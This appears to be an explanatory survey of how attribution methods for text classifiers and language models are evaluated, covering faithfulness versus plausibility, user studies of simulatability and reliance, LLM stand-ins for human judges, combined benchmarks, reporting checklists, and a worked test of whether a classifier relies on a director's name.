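Suppose a classifier has learned to predict "positive" for any review of a film called *Moonlit Harbour*, and it ignores every word except the title. Given "Moonlit Harbour is a warm, funny film", it predicts "positive". One attribution method gives its two highest scores to "Moonlit" and "Harbour", and another gives them to "warm" and "funny". Annotators would mark "warm" and "funny", so the first method gets an IoU of 0 and the second gets 1, even though the first is the one that describes the classifier correctly.

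Readers would probably also prefer the explanation that highlights the adjectives. They would then expect the classifier to call "Moonlit Harbour is a dull, lifeless film" negative, but it would call the review positive.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need one. They also object to tests that rely on correct labels supplied by people, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and people's ideas of what a model should do are a poor guide to why it made a mistake.

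Training can encourage such misleading highlights. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one part selects words from a review and another predicts the sentiment from those words alone. In their invented example, a reviewer is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. If developers train the selecting part to imitate human highlights, it could base its own decision on "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". The predicting part does receive only the highlighted word, but the highlight doesn't show that "Iran" decided the outcome.

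Basu and Chakraborty tested whether plausibility and faithfulness are correlated, using sentence pairs with human highlights, three models (GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B), and attributions from attention and gradients. They compared each text's IoU with its win rate against random words. All six correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value, and none was distinguishable from zero.

With about 400 examples per model, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so Basu and Chakraborty can't rule out a weaker one. Even a correlation of 0.14 would account for only 2% of the variation, far too little for human highlights to replace a faithfulness test. A more serious limitation is that, with the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 31% of the sentence pairs correctly, no better than guessing among three labels. There is little reason to expect a model that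 can't do the task to rely on the words people mark. The link might be stronger for models that do the task well, and results from one dataset may not hold for other tasks.

### When matching people is the aim

Some users don't care how the model works. If a moderator has to check hundreds of long comments, software can highlight the passages to read first, and the best highlights are the ones an experienced moderator would have marked. Overlap with human highlights directly measures how close a method comes to that. If a model classified a review by the film's title, a faithful attribution would highlight the title, which is useless to someone who wants to find the reviewer's opinion quickly.

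Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for highlights: disputing a decision, debugging a model and getting advice. A person disputing a decision needs to know which words the model did not use. A developer needs to know whether the model used the wrong part of the text or used the right part incorrectly. Both need faithful highlights. Someone seeking advice may trust the model more when its highlights look sensible, which is a mistake if they would look sensible whatever the model did.

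Human judgement is still essential in the search for shortcuts, but its role there is to judge the model, not the attribution method. Once other tests have given some reason to trust the scores, only a person can say that the word "Posting" shouldn't decide whether a message is about atheism.

### Predicting what a model will do

A common test of usefulness is simulatability, how well people can predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted the outputs of one classifier that sorted short film reviews into positive and negative, and another that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

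In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output on the same new inputs again. In the other version, students saw an input, the classifier's prediction and an edited copy of the input. They predicted the classifier's output for the copy with and without an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so students couldn't do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

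Before seeing explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on personal records. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.3 points on the records (margin of error 8.8) but by only 1.0 point on the reviews (margin of error 9.6). None of the other four kinds of explanation clearly helped on reviews either.

With a margin this wide, LIME could have helped by ten points on text or hurt by almost nine. The difference between its results on tables and text could also be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that LIME works better on tables. Any benefit on text was too small to detect with about 200 responses. Yin and Neubig's later study of GPT-2 also found only a small benefit.

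One test item suggests why attribution scores may not help. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the constant in its linear model was 0.91. Someone reading those numbers would not have expected the prediction to flip. LIME computes its scores only by removing words, so they are a poor guide to the effect of replacing them.

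Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on film reviews, 4.8, although it had hardly improved the students' own predictions there. Across all methods, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text. If ratings don't predict usefulness, studies that only ask people which explanation they like can't replace studies that give them a task.

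An explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented the model.

### How readers misread coloured text

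An accurate score can still mislead if people misread the display. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with every word shaded in red. The shades were random and unrelated to any real model. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model", from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings.

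The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word makes a bigger patch of colour. The same shade got lower ratings in longer sentences, and ratings rose gradually during the session. Words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than neutral ones, which suggests that people's own opinions of what mattered affected their ratings. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they found it hard to see why a full stop would be important. Someone who discounts implausible scores in this way will overlook the strange cues that attributions are supposed to expose.

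Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and Integrated Gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentiment did not recur with Integrated Gradients, so the evidence for it is weaker. Showing the scores as bar charts instead of shading removed the effect of word length.

The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues asked 100 crowdworkers to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the shading was random, a strongly shaded "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly shaded word from outside the phrase made its neighbour seem less important. When the shading showed SHAP scores, neighbours also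 changed the ratings, but in a different pattern. The researchers present the result as proof that such effects exist, not as a rule for correcting them. The result is still a reason to doubt displays that score each word separately.

### Checking a language model's answers

Users of current language models more often need to know whether an answer is right than which label a classifier will choose. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Some saw answers with highlights linking each fact to the question, and the others saw the same answers without them. The language models wrote the highlights themselves, so the highlights are not attribution scores, but they look much the same to readers.

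| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Students' accuracy when the answer was right | 84% | 79% |
| Students' accuracy when the answer was wrong | 55% | 72% |

Highlights made students faster and more inclined to accept whatever they read. Their accuracy rose five points on right answers and fell 17 points on wrong ones, so highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect a net benefit because models are usually right. However, accuracy varied widely between students, and with about 30 in each group, the five-point gain could easily be chance. The 17-point loss is less likely to be chance, and the main reason to check answers is to catch wrong ones.

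*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that written explanations similarly made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Providing sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, perhaps because readers can check a source.

### Why the results vary

These studies measure different skills. Predicting a classifier's output requires knowing how it behaves, including the mistakes it makes, while checking an answer requires knowing the facts. Tests of prediction also differ in difficulty. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one study in which people predicted a model's output from the explanation alone, and attention- and removal-based explanations proved useful. That test is easier than Hase and Bansal's because a single highlighted word, such as "terrible", can reveal the answer.

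How the explanations are displayed also changes the result, as the bar charts show, and participants' expertise probably does too. Hase and Bansal recruited students with some mathematical training because the explanations involve probabilities. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), 27 of the 36 participants had never worked with explanation methods. But even experts can trust explanations too much, as they did in a study by Kaur and colleagues that Jacovi and Goldberg cite.

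Testing every combination of method, task, display and audience would take a huge number of people. Hase and Bansal's margin of error of 9.6 points for LIME on film reviews came from 190 responses. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of responses, so cutting it to 2.4 points would take 16 times as many, or 3,040. Their whole study, which covered five methods and two datasets, had 2,166. Testing a new method, or even a new baseline for Integrated Gradients, requires new responses, and researchers can't simply bring back the same people because they may have learned from the earlier explanations.

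### Language models as stand-ins for people

To save money, some researchers replace the human participants with a language model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a Wikipedia passage. They gave it each model's answer to a first question, with or without an explanation of that answer. Explanations that named the sentence with the highest attribution score raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Those that named the highest-scored token changed it by about one point at most. The smaller models' own step-by-step reasoning raised it most, by 18 to 24 points.

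Sentences plausibly have an advantage over single words for human readers too, but it isn't clear what GPT-5-mini learned from the explanations. Hong and Roth found that Llama's reasoning raised correct predictions by 24 points for Llama itself and by 18 points on average for the other two models, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. The same could be true of the highlighted sentences.

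Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a related problem when they used language models as stand-ins for people to predict the output of text classifiers. They included equal numbers of the classifier's right and wrong predictions, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier even without knowing anything about it. Adding explanations, including LIME scores, produced similar small gains for three of the four stand-ins, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. Poché and colleagues conclude that solving the task directly seems to account for most of the stand-ins' predictions, but they don't claim that the stand-ins ignored the explanations.

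Hiding the class names creates another problem. If the classes are "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation can score well just by revealing that "Class 0" means "surgeon". A dummy explanation that did only this beat all the real concept-based explanations in the comparison. Highlighted words such as "surgery" could reveal the class name in the same way.

Poché and colleagues recommend including the dummy as a control and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes. For the classifier that reads only titles, these mistakes are bad reviews of *Moonlit Harbour*. A stand-in that judges the review for itself will wrongly predict "negative", while one that has learned about the title from the attribution scores will predict "positive".

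## Whether one standard evaluation is possible

Deletion tests, planted cues and studies with people can each rank a different method first. If researchers agreed on a single evaluation, developers wouldn't have to choose between these tests. The most direct way to build one is to run many tests on the same methods and combine the results.

### Combining several properties

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, did this with BERT, an LSTM and a CNN, a network that reads a text in short overlapping windows. The models classified sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. The study measures five properties of each attribution method:

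- **Agreement with people:** how highly the method ranks the words that annotators marked.
- **Confidence:** how accurately a simple regression can predict the model's confidence from the attribution scores.
- **Faithfulness:** how fast the model's performance falls as mask tokens replace 10%, 20% and finally 100% of the words, starting with the highest-scored.
- **Consistency across models:** whether two copies of a model get similar scores for a text when their internal activations on it are similar.
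- **Consistency across texts:** whether two texts get similar scores when they produce similar activations in one model.

The researchers compare activations because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. But they average the activations over layers and neurons, and very different computations can produce similar averages.

To get an overall result, Atanasova and colleagues rescaled every property to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The table gives some of the means for BERT. "L2" means the method takes the length of each token's vector, which removes the sign.

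| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (L2) | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Plain gradient (L2) | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley values (estimated) | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Removing one token | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Gradient times input (average) | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

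On film reviews, random scores beat Shapley values and the removal of single tokens. One reason is that random scores did almost as well as the best method on the faithfulness test (49.26 against 49.05, where lower is better). A method that uses no information about the model can therefore get a mean of 0.5 on this scale.

The gradient methods' lead also rests on fewer distinct methods than it seems to. Guided Backpropagation (L2) and the plain gradient (L2) have exactly the same faithfulness for BERT on sentence pairs, 38.01. They are probably the same method in this case, because BERT doesn't use the ReLUs that Guided Backpropagation alters. The study also leaves out Integrated Gradients.

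A bigger problem is that somebody has to decide how much each property counts. Take BERT on tweets, and let random scores count as 0 and the best method as 1 on each property. The study's figures then give:

| Property | Gradient times input (L2) | Shapley values (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0.18 |
| Confidence | 0.09 | 1 |
| Agreement with people | 1 | 0.71 |

When faithfulness and confidence are weighted equally, Shapley values win by 0.59 to 0.54. Gradient times input wins by 0.70 to 0.63 once agreement with people is added. Which method counts as the best explanation of the model would then depend on human highlights, which measure plausibility.

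The design of the confidence test also favours Shapley values, because they are complete and the regression only has to add them up. None of the five properties covers computation, although the Shapley estimates on tweets took about 260 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

Defenders of this approach can reply that nobody has to average the scores. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present *EvalxNLP*, a Python toolkit that runs eight attribution methods on a classifier and reports faithfulness, plausibility and complexity separately. When they tried it on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, SHAP on plausibility and Integrated Gradients on complexity. They conclude that practitioners have to choose a method by the property they care about most.

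Reporting a separate result for each criterion is more useful than reporting their mean, because some comparisons come out the same however the criteria are weighted. On the tweet data, LIME beats removing single tokens on faithfulness, confidence and agreement with people, so no weighting of those three would favour removal.

But a property can be a poor goal in itself. "Complexity" in the toolkit is partly an entropy, which is lowest when one word has all the importance. In the small classifier with "awful", "dreadful" and "slow", the removal scores (0, 0 and 0.4) have an entropy of 0, the best possible. The Shapley values (0.5, 0.5 and 0.4) have an entropy of 1.09, almost the worst possible for three words. A method that always gave all the importance to the first word of the text would also get 0.

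The faithfulness results also need careful interpretation. DeepLIFT's lead is clearest on the "soft" deletion tests, which Dhaini and colleagues prefer because they consider complete removal inaccurate. But Huang and Chan later found that a method can do well on soft sufficiency just by giving high scores to many words.

### Choosing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues would start from the user's task instead, and Nguyen argues the same for text generators. A precise question often has a right answer. If a user wants to know how much cutting "awful" would change the classifier's output, the right answer is 0, and a Shapley value of 0.5 is wrong, however well it does on other tests.

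Nguyen argues that no generic evaluation fits every question. In one of his examples, a masked-diffusion model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" over several rounds. A developer who wants to know which words of the prompt led to "Paris" can test the answer by removing words. If the question is instead in which round the model settled on Paris over other capitals, the attribution scores apply to rounds, so removing words can't test them. The developer has to disturb a round and run the remaining ones again.

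His rule for all such cases is to change only the features that can receive scores, keep fixed what the Attribution Contract fixes, and measure the model score it specifies. For a whole answer, this means removing parts of the prompt and recomputing the probability of the original text. Letting the model write a new answer tests something different. The choice between these tests matters, since string matching came first on one and last on the other in the biography experiment.

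If every paper defines its own question, results become harder to compare, and authors may pick a question that suits their method. To some extent this only makes an existing problem visible, and papers can still share a question, as the ones on ContextCite and AT2 do.

However, sharing a contract isn't enough, because its five elements don't include the baseline or the way of removing words. Switching from deleting words to replacing them reversed some of Basu and Chakraborty's results for attention.

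Some users also have no question yet, like the people who first noticed "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. It helps them to know how often a method ranks an unsuspected cue first. Researchers can measure this by planting cues, at least for the kinds of cue they think of planting. Once a word looks suspicious, the developer can ask a precise question about it.

### Standardising the report

Sarpong and Commey leave both the question and the method open and standardise what authors disclose. Their ten items cover what the scores explain, how the software computed them, and what evidence supports them. For Integrated Gradients on one film review, a completed checklist might look like this:

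| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and model score | BERT fine-tuned on film reviews; logit for "positive"; one review |
| 2. Features and display | Tokens; signed scores, without rescaling |
| 3. Baseline | A row of mask tokens |
| 4. Meaning of absence | The mask token's embedding takes the word's place |
| 5. Path or sampling | Straight line, 1,000 steps |
| 6. Axioms | Complete and linear; not guaranteed to predict deletions |
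| 7. Approximation | Scores add up to within 1% of the total; no random sampling |
| 8. Sanity check | Scores change when random weights replace the trained ones |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness of 0.19; the change in scores after small changes to the embeddings |
| 10. Known failures | The path runs through points that aren't real words |

This takes ten lines, lets a second developer repeat the computation, and helps when two papers disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both papers explain the same model score over the same units, then comparing their baselines and definitions of absence. The next step is to estimate each method's numerical error by running it with more computation. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. They don't consider it a fault that scores depend on the baseline, as long as authors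 state the baseline and don't present the scores as the only correct ones.

Disclosure doesn't make the scores right, though. Gradient times input often missed planted tokens on BERT, yet a developer using it could fill in every line of the list honestly, because the list doesn't require the test that would have revealed the problem.

Items 8 and 9 require some evidence, but not much. Pure noise can pass the kind of check that item 8 requires. Item 9 requires only one measure of faithfulness, so authors can report the most flattering one, although the survey says elsewhere that they should use several and report where these disagree. No item requires a comparison with random scores. In a sample checklist for a credit model, Sarpong and Commey report an infidelity of 0.012, but readers can't tell whether random scores would have done almost as well. Adding that comparison to item 9 would take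 authors little work and would rule out some empty results.

For models that generate text, the checklist also needs a line for what stays fixed. The survey treats attribution for large language models as an open problem and doesn't recommend a method for them. A developer could fill this gap by adding the elements of Nguyen's contract to the checklist.

Sarpong and Commey propose the list to authors and reviewers and note that it isn't a ratified standard. Legislation can call for an explanation without specifying how to test one. Atanasova and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation of 2016 for a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Those words come from a recital, a non-binding part of the regulation, and don't specify a method or a measure.

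### Building models that can be checked

Madsen and colleagues think that the search for a better test starts too late, since ordinary training never gave the model a clear response to missing words. They call attribution scores faithful if two conditions hold for a stated set of changes, such as masking words. The first, agreement, means that the scores predict what each change does to the logit:

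| actual change − change predicted from the scores | ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that the user will accept. The second, validity, means that training included changes of this kind. Gradients can fail on agreement, and zero vectors fail on validity.

This standard is clear, and anyone can test a prediction against the model. Their Steerling-8B model meets the second condition for masked words, since it learned from texts full of masks. Agreement is harder to achieve because, as the infidelity test showed, neither removal scores nor Shapley values correctly predict both the separate and the joint effects of removing "awful" and "dreadful". If a method predicts the joint effect by adding the two scores, the best compromise is 1/3 for each word, which is wrong by 1/3 every time. Training with masks doesn't change this as long as the model treats the two words as substitutes.

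The paper defines scores by masking, but the scores Steerling's software displays come from Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. In training, each token was either fully present or fully masked, so the points between a mask and a word are outside Steerling's training inputs, as they are for any other model. This contradicts Madsen and colleagues' argument that the path stays within the inputs the model was trained on.

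The paper's measured results mostly concern concepts, such as a topic or a tone. Before Steerling produces a logit, it splits its internal state into contributions from concepts and a remainder. The contributions and the remainder add up to the logit exactly. After instruction training, concepts accounted for 89% of the logits' total size, but some of those concepts were learned without any human label, so a person can't read all of them. The four interpretability measures that the paper tracks all concern concepts, and none shows how well token scores predict the effect of masking words.

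One experiment does support the idea of validity. Adding a concept's direction to a model's internal state should make the model write about that concept. Late in pretraining, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however strongly the direction was added. The researchers attributed this to the lack of such interventions in training, so they added some. This raised a combined score for concept and text quality to 1.19 out of 2, compared with 1.09 for an otherwise identical run. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model responds better to interventions that were part of its training.

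It is unclear how much capability Steerling loses. The base model's benchmark average is fairly close to that of its peers, but the gap is wider after instruction training, when Steerling scores 33.6% and five open models of similar size average 45.4%. Steerling's pretraining used less computation, which could explain much of the difference. Madsen and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because their company offers Steerling in a product. Nguyen co-wrote the paper.

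All this is less useful to people who use existing models. They can fine-tune a model on masked text, but the guarantees are weaker and the model being explained is no longer the original. Someone who can only query a commercial model can't meet the validity condition. Anyone can still use the agreement test if the model returns probabilities, which involves masking random sets of words and checking whether the attribution scores predict the resulting changes in probability better than shuffled scores do.

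### Deciding about one name

A developer with a specific suspicion doesn't have to wait for a standard evaluation. For example, one who suspects that a BERT classifier rates film reviews more highly because they mention Clint Eastwood can replace his name with another director's and check whether the rating drops. Deleting the name would answer a slightly different question and could leave a broken sentence.

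The logit for "positive" is a better model score here than the probability. Changing the name in a glowing review might lower the probability only from 0.99 to 0.98, but this lowers the logit by 0.7. The same drop in logit would take a borderline review from a probability of 0.60 to 0.43 and change its label.

The planted-token results for BERT suggest two candidate methods: the gradient norm, and LIME with 3,000 copies, which also gives a sign.

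A dry run with another planted name, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, then shows which candidate works on this classifier. It needs one copy of the classifier that has learned to rely on the name and a control copy trained without any incentive to do so. On 100 reviews of 20 tokens each, a random ranking would put the name first about 5 times, and would do so 11 times or more only about 1% of the time. Suppose the gradient norm puts the name first 90 times in the copy that relies on it and 60 times in the control, while LIME puts it first 80 times in the copy that relies on it and 8 times in the control. Both methods beat chance in the copy that relies on the name, but LIME would be the better choice, despite finding the name less often there, because the gradient norm often highlights it in the control too.

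If LIME now ranks "eastwood" highly in many real reviews, that strengthens the suspicion that the classifier relies on the name. A low rank wouldn't rule this out, because another word in the review may have the same effect as the name. Either way, the next step is to test the classifier directly by replacing Eastwood's name with those of 20 other directors in each of 200 reviews that mention him.

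The developer should replace the full name everywhere it occurs, since a partial swap such as "Clint Scorsese" would test something else. The other names should be about as common in the training data as Eastwood's. The swaps give an average logit for each of the 21 names over the same 200 reviews. If the classifier treated the names alike, apart from chance differences, each would be equally likely to rank first, so Eastwood's would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%. With 99 other names, the chance is 1%, but the test requires 20,000 runs.

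Ranking first isn't enough to call the name a problem, because its lead could be too small to matter. Setting a limit before looking at the results helps, for example that swapping the name should change the label in no more than 2% of reviews. Even if no label changes in 200 independent reviews, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so a much stricter limit would need more reviews.

If the swap shows a large effect and LIME doesn't, the developer should trust the swap's result, because the swap makes the change the question is about. If neither shows an effect, the name is probably not the cause, but the classifier may have learned the titles of Eastwood's films instead, which are still in the reviews. The developer could reasonably replace LIME's highest-scored words in these reviews next.
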